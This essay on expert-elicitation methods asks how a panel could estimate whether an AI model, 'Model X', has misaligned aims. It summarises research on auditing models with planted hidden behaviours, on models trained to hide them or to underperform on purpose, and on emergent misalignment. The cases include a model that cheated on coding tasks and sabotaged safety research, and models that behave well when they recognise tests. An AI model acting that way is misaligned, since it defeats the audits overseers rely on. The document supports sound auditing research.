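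## Finding test questions about AI systems with known answers

The seed questions for a panel on Model X have to resemble the target question, because Cooke's early study found that experts' general-knowledge scores do not predict their performance in their own field. Even questions about AI can be too different from the target question, since someone who forecasts chip sales well may still be poor at interpreting a transcript.

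The best test questions would be about ordinary commercial models, but nobody has a reliable record of which ones have misaligned aims. The nearest substitutes are questions about models that researchers have deliberately given a hidden aim, alignment experiments whose results are not yet public, and the test results of a model that is about to be released.

### Models with planted aims

A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known flaw or hidden aim so that they can test detection methods on it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of gaming its reward and trained it to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. In a separate experiment by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could only query the models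 and read their answers failed to identify the ones that were underperforming on purpose.

Experiments like these are hard to repeat, because the teams can't investigate the same model again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and built 56 test models, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on example conversations and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown the behaviour.

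Many of the models readily admitted their behaviour, so Sheshadri and colleagues also trained them not to, using a weaker and a stronger method. Before this training, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%. The stronger method cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

The agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

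| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts and summaries from an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Answers from a version of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A helper model that wrote many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Extra evidence sometimes made the agent perform worse. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. When the agent read the audit summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it otherwise would. One model became increasingly peppy as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy even though the summaries described it directly. A human panel that relies on summaries could make similar mistakes, so the seed questions should come with evidence files in the same form as the file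 on Model X.

These success rates don't show how well anyone can judge whether a model has a hidden aim. The agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour, so it only had to name the behaviour, and it had ten attempts. A panel on Model X has to decide whether there is anything to find. The organisers would therefore need to add clean controls, which are models given similar training on harmless material.

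Suppose the organisers prepare 20 evidence files, ten on models with a planted aim and ten on controls, and each expert estimates the probability that each model has a planted aim. An expert who gives the planted models 70% on average and the controls 20% can tell the two groups apart. An expert who answers 50% for all 20 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the planted models from the controls.

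The organisers should tell the experts that half the models have a planted aim, because otherwise the answers will partly reflect guesses about the proportion. Evidence that should raise an expert's probability from 50% to 75% on a seed question should raise it only to 25% on Model X if the expert starts there at 10%. The seed questions can test how well an expert judges the strength of evidence, but not whether 10% was the right starting point.

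Cooke's formulas also need questions about quantities. The organisers can ask the panel in how many of 50 scenarios a model will show its planted behaviour, which Sheshadri and colleagues measured for each of their AuditBench models. The panel would need newly trained models because the AuditBench models and their behaviours are public.

### Planted and natural aims

Planted aims may be easier to find than natural ones because researchers usually add them through brief, narrow training at the end. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that this training changes a network in a geometrically concentrated way, so investigators can isolate the changes by comparing the network before and after. An aim that arose gradually over all of training might be spread more widely, and investigators would have no clean earlier version of the network for comparison.

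Planted aims may also be harder to find than natural ones, because researchers train models to hide them, and a natural aim need not come with such training. Owain Evans, who directs the research nonprofit Truthful AI, points out in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that today's misaligned models often write their plans into their visible reasoning. He adds that they don't do so consistently and that it is unclear how long this will remain a useful clue.

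Even among planted aims, difficulty depends heavily on the training. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 additional tools than with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group best represents the difficulty of auditing future frontier models.

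The organisers can use this variation to test whether skill carries over, by scoring each expert separately on document-trained and conversation-trained models. If the experts who do best on one kind do no better than average on the other, there is little reason to think their skill extends to Model X. If the same experts do well on both, that is some evidence of a general ability, though all the models would still be planted cases.

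Many of the planted behaviours are also closer to habits than to aims. A model that gets peppier during a conversation isn't necessarily trying to bring anything about. The definition written for Model X requires a model to look for another route when someone blocks its usual one, so the organisers should test a model organism for this before using it as a seed.

For controls, the organisers know only that no one planted an aim. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that Llama already had, so an investigator could find a real problem that nobody had planted. If a control had such a problem, an expert who gave it a 60% probability of having a misaligned aim might be right and still lose points.

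Models that became misaligned by accident are closer to the target. Evans describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a Claude model on coding tasks, some of which allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat, then developed bad behaviours unrelated to those tasks, and tried to sabotage safety research when Anthropic used it on a real codebase. In another case, Anthropic trained models to answer even harmful requests to measure dangerous capabilities. These models turned out to have malicious tendencies that Anthropic had neither intended nor noticed.

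The organisers could include a few known cases of accidental misalignment as seed questions, with names and identifying details removed. But specialists may still recognise them. The sample is also biased towards misalignment that someone managed to find, so an expert could do well on every known case and still miss the kind that stays hidden.

### Experiments that are about to be published

In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice and asserting that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

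Before publishing, they surveyed researchers who did not know the results. The respondents rated how surprising each item would be in a long list of possible findings that included the real ones. They rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans, according to posts by Evans quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a later study of the effect, describes this as a pre-registered survey of experts who failed to predict the result. After publication, several people on social media called the finding obvious. The survey is a good defence against such hindsight because it recorded opinions in advance.

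The mixed list is worth copying because asking only about the result that occurred would hint at the answer. But ratings of surprise, like other verbal judgements, can't be scored for calibration, so a panel would need to give probabilities for the same list. A question that almost everyone gets wrong also does little to separate good experts from bad ones, although it may reveal a shared blind spot.

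Experts are unlikely to find such questions too easy. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), three or four researchers predicted the results of each of six experiments and were often wrong, even though one of them was running the experiment. But the questions take time. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) recruited 25 specialists to predict which of two research ideas would work better, for 45 pairs of ideas. They worked in groups of five, and each group spent a combined total of more than 45 minutes on each prediction, or about nine minutes per person. At that pace, 20 questions would take an expert at least three hours. Panel members would also have to answer alone, because a group's prediction can't be used to weight its individual members.

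The published answer to a test question may change later. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples were enough to undo emergent misalignment almost at once. This result was largely due to the length of the training responses. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. An expert who had predicted a quick and lasting recovery would have looked right after the first experiment and wrong after the second. The organisers can avoid disputes by asking about one number from one specified experiment, but the experts then lose points for failing to foresee a quirk of its design.

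Skill at these forecasts shows some understanding of what training does to a model, which probably helps an expert choose a starting probability for Model X. It is much weaker evidence that the expert can read 50 transcripts and recognise a hidden aim. Model organisms mostly test this second ability, so a panel has good reason to use both kinds of question and to report the scores separately.

### An upcoming model's test results

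Developers publish many test results when they release a model, and organisers can ask experts to forecast these results a few weeks earlier. For example, the experts could predict the share of audit transcripts in which internal readouts link a model's sense of being tested to a choice it made. Anthropic published this share for Mythos 5.2. These questions suit Cooke's format, and no one outside the developer can look up the answers before release. The developer's own staff would have to skip these questions.

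A seed question has to specify in advance the judge, the prompts and the score at which a response counts as misaligned, because test results depend on all three. In *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge*, jfpio reports that three automated judges rated 9.85%, 5.75% and 0.50% of the same responses as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the rate also depends on the choice of prompts and the cutoff score.

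Of the three substitutes, this one has the weakest link to the target. An expert can often do well by extrapolating from earlier models, without any opinion about the new model's aims. Suppose two experts both predict that a new model will misbehave in 2% of tests. One thinks the model has good aims, while the other thinks it has misaligned aims but will recognise the tests and behave. If the result is 2%, both get the same credit, although they disagree about the target question.

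These forecasts are still useful for catching overconfidence. If an expert's 90% ranges contain only half the published results, readers have reason to doubt that expert's narrow range for Model X. But questions about model organisms and accidental cases should get most of the weight, because they require experts to judge something like a hidden aim.

### One surprise, many wrong answers

Cooke's calibration score assumes that the seeds are independent, but seeds about AI models often won't be. Suppose a panel answers 20 questions about how often models in a company's new family will cheat on various tasks. The company has quietly changed its training, and all the models cheat much less than anyone expected. Most of the true values fall in the experts' lowest bins, and even a well-calibrated expert gets a terrible score because of this one unexpected change.

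In one of Calleo's simulations with dependent seeds, the usual formula gave a score below 0.05 to 10% of perfectly calibrated experts when there were ten seeds and to 62% when there were 100. The rate should be 5%. Adding seeds made the problem worse because the formula treated each one as independent evidence.

Calleo's correction uses the design effect, a term from survey statistics. It is the factor by which dependence between the seeds inflates the average test statistic of a perfectly calibrated expert. With T for the test statistic, which is 2N × I(s, p) in Cooke's formula:

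effective number of seeds = number of seeds ÷ design effect

corrected score = probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least T ÷ design effect

Ben, the overconfident expert from the earlier example, had a test statistic of 12.4 on 20 seeds and a score of 0.006. If the design effect is 1.7, the 20 seeds provide about as much information as 12 independent ones. Dividing 12.4 by 1.7 gives 7.3, which raises Ben's score to about 0.06. Ben's ranges haven't changed, but there is less evidence that they are too narrow. Ana's score barely changes, so Ben's share of the weight rises from 2% to about 16%.

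A design effect of this size is realistic. Calleo estimated it for three panels whose seeds covered the same kinds of quantity in several regions and periods:

| Panel | Seeds | Worth about | Range under other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 21 | 11 | 8 to 15 |
| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | 13 | 10 to 15 |
| Oil and economic growth | 20 | 11 | 8 to 14 |

There is also a limit to what more seeds can achieve. The relevant correlation is between surprises, meaning how far each true value lies above or below what the expert expected, relative to the expert's range. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least ρ, then under Calleo's model with Cooke's usual three quantiles:

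effective number of seeds < 3.684 ÷ ρ

At a correlation of 0.25, the seed questions are equivalent to at most about 15 independent ones, however many the experts answer. The actual number can be much lower. If every pair has a correlation of exactly 0.25, Calleo's formula implies that 20 seed questions are equivalent to about eight independent ones, and 100 to about 11.

### Spreading seeds across model families

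Seeds from several model families provide more independent evidence than the same number from one family, because models in a family share a base network, much of their training data and often the same automated judge. Using one family is easier, since its developer can supply 20 evidence files in the same format. But if the correlation between surprises is 0.5 within a family and zero between families, then by Calleo's formula 20 seeds from one family are equivalent to about four independent ones, compared with about 12 for four seeds from each of five families.

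The main AuditBench models all derive from Llama 3.3 70B, and each behaviour appears in four of them. An expert who misjudges how Llama normally responds could be wrong about many of them for the same reason, even when the models' behaviours differ.

Calleo estimates dependence by listing each seed's attributes, such as region and period, and assuming that seeds that share more attributes have more strongly correlated surprises. For AI models, the attributes could be the developer, the base model, the training method, the planted behaviour and the judge. The organisers can list these attributes before choosing the seeds and avoid questions that share most of them.

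The correction itself depends on such choices. Calleo corrected one terrorism panel expert's score from 0.015 to 0.079 using all the attributes, but only to 0.017 using just the type of quantity. A panel on Model X should therefore publish its weights under several plausible design effects.

The correction also does not make the pooled forecasts more accurate. In one set of simulated panels with strongly dependent seeds, the original weights reduced the error on new questions by 17% compared with equal weights, and the corrected weights reduced it by 14%. According to Calleo, when some experts are clearly worse than others, an overly harsh score still takes weight away from the worse ones. The correction is more useful for deciding whether the seeds justify calling an expert badly calibrated or excluding that expert.

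A harder problem is telling a shared surprise from a shared bias. If 20 models from one company all cheat more than the panel expected, the company may have made a change no one could have foreseen, or the experts may all have been too optimistic. Calleo shows that one set of results cannot fully separate these explanations. Seed questions about unrelated developers' models help, because one company's training change would not affect them. If the experts are too optimistic about those models as well, bias is the more likely explanation, unless the whole industry adopted the same change at once.

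## Combining the experts' answers into one probability

Suppose five experts finish the last round with probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 30% that Model X has misaligned aims. Using their answers in a risk assessment requires a single figure, so the organisers need a rule for calculating it. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) reviews the many rules in use and finds no consensus on which is best.

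### One panel, five results

Some of the rules work with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Their logarithm, the log-odds, is zero at 50% and negative below it. Equal steps in log-odds multiply the odds by equal factors, so the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as large as the step from 1% to 10%.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle answer | 2% |
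| Linear pool with equal weights | (0.1 + 1 + 2 + 10 + 30) ÷ 5 | 8.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Average the five log-odds and convert back | 2.4% |
| Performance-weighted linear pool | 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 | 3.1% |
| Extremized geometric pool | Double the average log-odds and convert back | 0.06% |

For the performance weights, we assume that the experts who gave the lowest and highest probabilities earned no weight from their answers to the seed questions, and that the other three earned 50%, 30% and 20%.

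The largest result is almost 140 times the smallest. Dropping one expert changes the equal-weight average by at most a factor of 2.6, from 8.6% to 3.3%, when the expert dropped is the one who said 30%. Switching from that average to the geometric mean, with all five experts included, changes the result by a factor of 3.5. Organisers who choose the rule after seeing the answers can therefore pick one that gives the result they want.

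When the probabilities are small, the average depends mostly on the highest answer. Here, the 30% answer accounts for six of the average's 8.6 percentage points. The experts who said 0.1% and 1% disagree by a factor of ten, but if the first had also said 1%, the average would rise by less than 0.2 points.

### What each rule assumes

A linear pool weights each expert by the probability that they are right, on the assumption that only one of them is. If the five experts on Model X are equally likely to be right, 8.6% is the correct figure.

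Linear pools also keep totals consistent. Suppose the organisers split "misaligned aims" into hidden and open ones. One expert says 40% hidden, 10% open and 50% none, while another says 10%, 40% and 50%. Both experts put the total chance of misaligned aims at 50%, and a linear pool gives 50% too. A geometric pool of the three categories, rescaled to add up to 100%, gives 44%, though it would have given 50% if the organisers had not split the question.

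The geometric mean of odds treats the experts' answers as noisy readings of the same evidence. Its main advantage is that it is consistent with Bayes' rule. Suppose all five experts read a new transcript, and each judges that it triples the odds of misaligned aims. The geometric pool rises to 7% whether the organisers update each expert's answer before pooling or pool the answers and then update the result. The linear pool gives 18% if they update first and 22% if they pool first.

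The weakness of the geometric pool is its sensitivity to very low answers. A single answer of 0% makes the whole pool zero, which Williams and colleagues give as one reason to prefer linear pools. Researchers often replace zeros with a small number. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar used 0.1% in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2015). The size of the replacement affects the result. If the lowest expert on Model X had said 0%, replacing it with 0.1% would give a pool of 2.4%, and replacing it with 0.01% would give 1.6%.

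An expert with a stake in the result could skew either the geometric pool or the average. If the lowest expert works for the developer and says 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the geometric pool falls from 2.4% to 0.6%. If the highest expert wants to stop the release and says 90% instead of 30%, the average rises to 21%. The median stays the same in both cases.

Taking the median treats answers far from the middle as more likely to be mistakes than insights. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues point out in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* (2021) that ignoring outliers helps only if they are not in the direction of the truth. They compared 21 rules for combining answers on predictions about whether research findings would replicate, and some of the same rules on two sets of forecasts of world events. The median was among the worst rules on at least one measure in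 each dataset. They suggest that people who remain outliers after an IDEA discussion may have good reasons for their answers. On Model X, the expert who said 30% might be the only one who read a crucial transcript properly.

A performance-weighted pool has the same properties as the linear pool, but it also relies on the assumption that experts who do better on the seed questions will do better on the target question. It can be just as sensitive to a high answer. If the 20% weight had gone to the expert who said 30% instead of the one who said 10%, the result would have been 7.1% instead of 3.1%.

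The median, the linear pools and the geometric pool all give results between the lowest and highest answers. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* shows that any rule whose result always falls strictly inside this range wastes information when forecasters use different evidence accurately. If several people have separate reasons for believing something, the group has more reason to believe it than any one member does.

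### Why averaging calibrated experts gives an underconfident result

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that even when different forecasts are each calibrated, their weighted average is not, except in trivial cases such as giving one forecaster all the weight. The average is underconfident, with probabilities too close to the middle.

An example from Satopää and colleagues helps to show why. A basket contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it is two-headed. Each sees a separate flip. A forecaster who sees heads should say 67%, and one who sees tails should say 0%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their average is not:

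| Flips | Forecasts | Average | Correct probability given both flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 67% and 67% | 67% | 80% |
| One head, one tail | 67% and 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Two tails | 0% and 0% | 0% | 0% |

The coin is two-headed 80% of the time when the average is 67%, and never when the average is 33%. To correct for this, Ranjan and Gneiting pass the average through a curve that moves it toward 0% or 100%.

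The theorem applies to calibrated experts, but real experts are often overconfident. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, cites work by Stephen Hora showing that a linear pool of overconfident experts can be better calibrated than the individual experts, because their disagreement widens the pooled distribution. If the experts on Model X are overconfident, correcting the pool for underconfidence could worsen its calibration.

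### When to extremize

Extremizing means moving a pooled probability further from 50%. With the geometric pool, organisers usually raise the odds to a power k, which is the same as multiplying the log-odds by k:

extremized odds = (geometric mean of odds)ᵏ

The example uses k = 2, and the result of 0.06% is lower than any expert's answer.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains why this can improve accuracy. One reason is that probabilities stop at 0% and 100%. An expert whose considered view is 1% can err upwards by many points but downwards by only one, so random errors push the average towards 50%. This does not affect the median, or arguably the average of log-odds. The other reason applies to the average, the median and the average of log-odds. Experts know they have seen only part of the evidence, so each one gives a cautious answer. The group has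 seen more of it than any one member, so its answer should be less cautious.

The second reason depends on the experts having different evidence. If both forecasters in the coin example see the same flip and it comes up heads, the correct combined probability is still 67%. If they see different flips and both come up heads, it is 80%. Their forecasts are identical in the two cases, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can give the right answer in both. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes ordinary pooling as a kind of averaging of the evidence, whereas combining separate evidence requires something more like adding it.

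Satopää and colleagues turned this into a model in which each forecaster sees part of a shared body of information. The less those parts overlap, the more the combined forecast needs extremizing, and with complete overlap it needs none. The results of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency fit this model. Extremizing generally improved the crowd's average, but the average forecasts from teams of the best forecasters, who were well informed and worked together, often needed little or none.

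A panel on Model X resembles those teams. Its members read the same evidence file, see one another's reasons and perhaps discuss them, which increases the overlap in what they know. If they all said 2% because they had read the same clean audit, doubling the log-odds would count that audit twice. Panels should therefore start from k = 1, which means no extremizing, and change it only if they can show that members relied on different evidence.

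The evidence for extremizing comes from a different kind of question. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) used answers from more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical events. Their formula, which has one adjustable parameter, beat several common rules. In the 2015 work, Satopää and colleagues tested their information model on 44 top forecasters and 123 events. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. The simple average scored 0.132, the geometric mean of odds 0.128 and the new model 0.123. Always giving the overall frequency of the events would have scored 0.152.

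In Hanea and colleagues' comparison, an extremized average was among the best rules on at least three of four measures in every dataset, although they considered none of the differences between rules significant. They chose how strongly to extremize using the known outcomes, which gave that rule an advantage. Extremizing moves the average further from 50%, which helps only when the average is already on the right side, as the plain average was more than 84% of the time. Their setting for the replication predictions would turn the Model X panel's average of 8.6% into about 0.004%. They fitted that setting to 25 research claims, about half of which were true, so applying it to Model X would be reckless.

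Half is an important figure here, because the theory calls for moving the pool away from the experts' starting probability. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) makes this point, and 50% is the right centre only if the experts started there. If they shared a different starting probability, the formula becomes:

pooled log-odds = starting log-odds + k × (average log-odds − starting log-odds)

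The same five answers then give very different results with k = 2:

| Shared starting probability | Extremized result |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 5.8% |

If the experts started at 1% and the geometric pool of their answers is 2.4%, the evidence has on balance raised their probabilities. Adding up their evidence should raise the result further, but the usual formula would lower it to 0.06%. Hanea and colleagues note that forecasters rarely know the right starting point. A panel can at least learn where its members started by asking them for starting probabilities and likelihood ratios.

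The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises a further worry, that the analyst can choose k freely. A developer who wanted a low figure could justify k = 2 by citing the forecasting tournaments. The organisers should fix k before the experts give their first estimates, and should also publish the result without extremizing.

### Weighting experts on a yes-or-no question

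Cooke's weights are based on the ranges experts give for quantities, but the organisers can also use them to average the experts' probabilities on a yes-or-no question. *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients* took a similar approach to medical judgments. Nine participants answered 14 seed questions and estimated the probability that each patient in a set of case descriptions would die within 30 days. Two surgical residents together received 93% of the weight. Across the cases, the pooled probabilities ranged from 21% to 63% with equal weights and from 12% to 51% with performance weights.

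The performance-weighted figures were lower in every case, but seed scores can't show that they were closer to the truth. Whether they were closer depends on whether people who give good ranges also give good probabilities.

The alternative is to use yes-or-no seeds, such as whether each of 20 models has a planted aim, and to score the probabilities directly. The Brier score is one option. The logarithmic score is another:

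logarithmic score = −ln(probability the expert gave to what turned out to be true)

The two scores differ most when an expert is confident and wrong. Suppose a model has a planted aim. An expert who said 2% gets a Brier score of 0.96 and one who said 0.1% gets 0.998, so the Brier score hardly distinguishes them. Their logarithmic scores are 3.9 and 6.9. A panel that will report small probabilities has reason to prefer the logarithmic score, since it matters a great deal whether events given a one-in-a-thousand chance actually happen one time in 50. But an expert who gives 0% to something true gets an infinite penalty, so the organisers need to set a minimum answer in advance.

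The analyst must also choose how to turn scores into weights. If one expert always gives 70% to the true answer over 20 seeds and another always gives 60%, weights in proportion to 1 ÷ Brier score are 64% and 36%. A strict Bayesian who thinks one of the two must be right would multiply together the probabilities each gave to the true answers, which produces weights of 96% and 4%. With more seeds, the Bayesian method would give nearly all the weight to one expert.

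Scores on yes-or-no questions are also noisy. If a perfectly calibrated expert gives one of the two answers a probability of 80% on each of 20 independent questions, there is about a 9% chance that the expert's Brier score will be no better than that of someone who says 50% every time. Hanea and colleagues say that organisers need many more seeds for probabilities than for quantities, and that organisers therefore often avoid probability seeds altogether. They add that the favourable tests of performance weights all concerned quantities.

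Hanea and colleagues therefore tried substitutes for seed scores, including quiz results, the number of distinct reasons an expert gave and how narrow the expert's range was. Weights based on ranges did reasonably well, but they could not conclude that such substitutes were worth the trouble. In their review, McAndrew and colleagues likewise describe elaborate weighting as marginally better than equal weights.

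Instead of giving an overconfident expert less weight, the organisers can correct the expert's answers. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes a formula introduced by Uday Karmarkar:

corrected probability = pᵂ ÷ (pᵂ + (1 − p)ᵂ)

This multiplies the log-odds by W. Values below 1 make the answer less extreme, and values above 1 make it more extreme. If an expert's seed answers suggest W = 0.5, an answer of 0.1% becomes 3%. But halving the log-odds moves the answer towards 50%, which suits the seeds, because half of them have planted aims, but may not suit Model X. If the expert started at 10% and moved to 0.1% after seeing the evidence, it makes more sense to halve that movement on the log-odds scale, which gives 1%.

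Extremizing has had successes, which are some evidence for recalibration because both use the same kind of curve. But those successes mostly used a single correction for the whole group, estimated from many questions. Estimating a separate W for each expert from 20 answers is much less reliable. Organisers who both recalibrate and extremize should check the combined effect, because applying W = 0.5 to every expert and then extremizing with k = 2 gives exactly the original geometric pool.

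A more modest approach is to shrink the performance weights towards equal ones:

final weight = s × (1 ÷ number of experts) + (1 − s) × performance weight

With s = 0.5, the weights in the Model X example change from 0%, 50%, 30%, 20% and 0% to 10%, 35%, 25%, 20% and 10%. The combined probability rises from 3.1% to 5.9%, halfway to the equal-weight average. Dharmarathne, Nane and colleagues (2023) apply the idea of shrinkage to Cooke's weights in *Shrinking the Variance in Experts’ “Classical” Weights Used in Expert Judgment Aggregation*. The main reasons to shrink the weights are that the scores are noisy and equal weights usually do well. Shrunken weights do slightly worse when some experts really are worse than others, as in Calleo's simulations.

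With about 20 yes-or-no seed questions, a panel on Model X would do best to stay close to equal weights and use the scores mainly to identify experts who can't tell planted models from controls. The equal-weight linear pool is a sensible main result because one expert's high answer still shows in it. It tends to be underconfident, but that is tolerable when missing a danger is the worse mistake. The panel should report the geometric pool as well. If one is several times the other, as with 8.6% and 2.4%, readers can see that the combined probability depends heavily on how much they trust the highest answer.

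### When the answers fall into two camps

Suppose that on a panel of 11, six experts put the probability of misaligned aims at 2% and five put it at 60%. The linear pool gives 28% and the geometric pool 13%, though no expert on the panel believes either figure. The median is 2%, but it would rise to 60% if one expert moved from 2% to 60%. A developer that delays release at 10% would go ahead if it used the median and delay if it used either pool.

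The size of each camp is a poor guide to which is right. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* warns that the share of experts who give an estimate may not match the probability that it is correct. That share depends largely on whom the organisers recruit. If they had invited three people from the high camp and eight from the low one, the average would have been 18%. With the same evidence but the numbers reversed, it would have been 44%.

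Weighting experts by performance may not resolve their disagreement. In *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, when experts expressed their uncertainty as histograms, more than 90% of the weight went to two who had given opposing answers to the main question, and the weighted average was 0.09. With another way of asking, the weights were more even and the weighted average was 0.19.

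The right response to a split panel depends on why it split. If the camps mean different things by "aim", they have answered different questions, and averaging their answers makes no sense. The organisers should reword the question or report a separate result for each meaning.

If the camps disagree about a fact, the organisers can ask about it separately. Suppose every expert on the panel thinks there is a 65% chance of misaligned aims if Model X recognised its audits as tests, because its good behaviour would then be weak evidence, and a 1% chance if it did not. An expert whose overall answer is 2% must then put the probability that the model recognised the audits at about 2%, and an expert whose overall answer is 60% must put it at about 92%. Since the experts disagree only about this, an experiment on whether the model recognises tests would help more than any pooling rule.

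Sometimes the organisers will find no such fact, because the camps start from different probabilities or weigh the whole file differently. They should then publish both figures, with the reasons for each, instead of a single number. A developer that has to calculate an expected harm can still combine them, provided it states how likely it thinks each camp is to be right. Giving the high camp a 25% chance of being right produces an overall probability of 16.5%, and giving it a 75% chance produces 45.5%. Because the developer chooses the weights, it should not present the result as the panel's.

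## Why experts with the same training and assumptions err together

If all 11 experts on a panel say 2%, their agreement gives much better grounds for confidence when they reached that figure separately, from different evidence, than when they are former colleagues who have read the same audits and made the same assumption about them. In either case, the agreement would look reassuring and the organisers would hardly need a pooling rule.

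### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose n experts each estimate the number of runs, out of 100, in which Model X will cheat. An expert's error is the estimate minus the true number. Assume that over many such questions, each expert's errors average zero and have the same variance σ², and any two experts' errors have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that knowing one expert's error doesn't help in guessing another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always make the same error.

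The variance of the summed errors is made up of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] ÷ n² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ n

The second term shrinks as the panel grows. The first term is the common error, the part that all the experts share, and it stays the same however many join. An average of m independent experts would have a variance of σ² ÷ m, so setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number of experts:

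effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

This result comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), which calls the upper limits "remarkably low". The limit is 1 ÷ ρ.

| Correlation of errors | 5 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
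| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and recruiting another 90 raises this only to 1.98.

Shared error is also hard to detect from the experts' answers. Suppose each expert's typical error (the standard deviation) is 20 runs and the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.5. The average of ten experts then has a typical error of about 15 runs. But the experts' estimates differ only because of the errors they don't share, so the estimates have a standard deviation of about 14. An analyst who assumes the experts are independent would divide 14 by the square root of ten and report a typical error of about 4.5 runs, less than a third of the true value.

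The same algebra works for probabilities if the organisers average the experts' log-odds. Each expert's error is then the difference between their log-odds and the log-odds that someone who interpreted all the obtainable evidence perfectly would give.

### How strongly experts' errors are correlated

Researchers can measure this correlation with seed questions, whose true answers are known. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, examined expert panels from Delft University of Technology studies and recorded whether each expert's median was above or below the true value. On a nuclear-safety panel of eight experts, the average correlation between experts' records was about 0.55. If their errors were correlated to the same degree, the eight experts were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. For five property investment managers, the average was 0.32, which under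 the same assumption makes them equivalent to about 2.2.

Kallen and Cooke tested 26 panels and rejected the hypothesis that the experts were independent in only 12 of them. They thought this might be weaker evidence of dependence than many people would have expected. However, the result depended heavily on the number of seed questions. They rejected independence in 10 of the 11 panels with 19 or more, but in only 2 of the 15 with fewer. The panels with fewer than 19 may have had too few questions for the test to detect dependence.

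Their measure also misses the most extreme case of shared error, in which every panel member overestimates every answer. An expert whose medians are all too high has a record with no variation, so it cannot be correlated with another expert's. The panel would therefore show no correlation, even though averaging its members' estimates would not correct the error.

Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, examined every study in the Delft database, and the results support the view that dependence is common. Correlations between different experts were more common than correlations between one expert's answers to different questions. Where experts were correlated, methods that accounted for the correlation produced better forecasts.

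Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, mathematically modeled judges who all see the same clues. Each judge weights the clues, adds them up and makes some random errors. The judges' answers become more alike if there are more clues, if the clues are correlated with one another, or if the judges weight them similarly. They become less alike if each judge relies heavily on a few clues or makes larger random errors. The correlation between the clues had the largest effect over most of the range studied.

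Their formula implies that two judges' answers would have a correlation of about 0.87 even if the judges ranked eight clues by importance in completely unrelated ways. This assumes that the clues have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, and that the judges weight them in proportion to their ranks and make small random errors. For Model X, the clues might be eight tests that all used the same simulated office and the same automated grader. An interpretability researcher and a psychologist could disagree about which tests matter and still give nearly the same answer.

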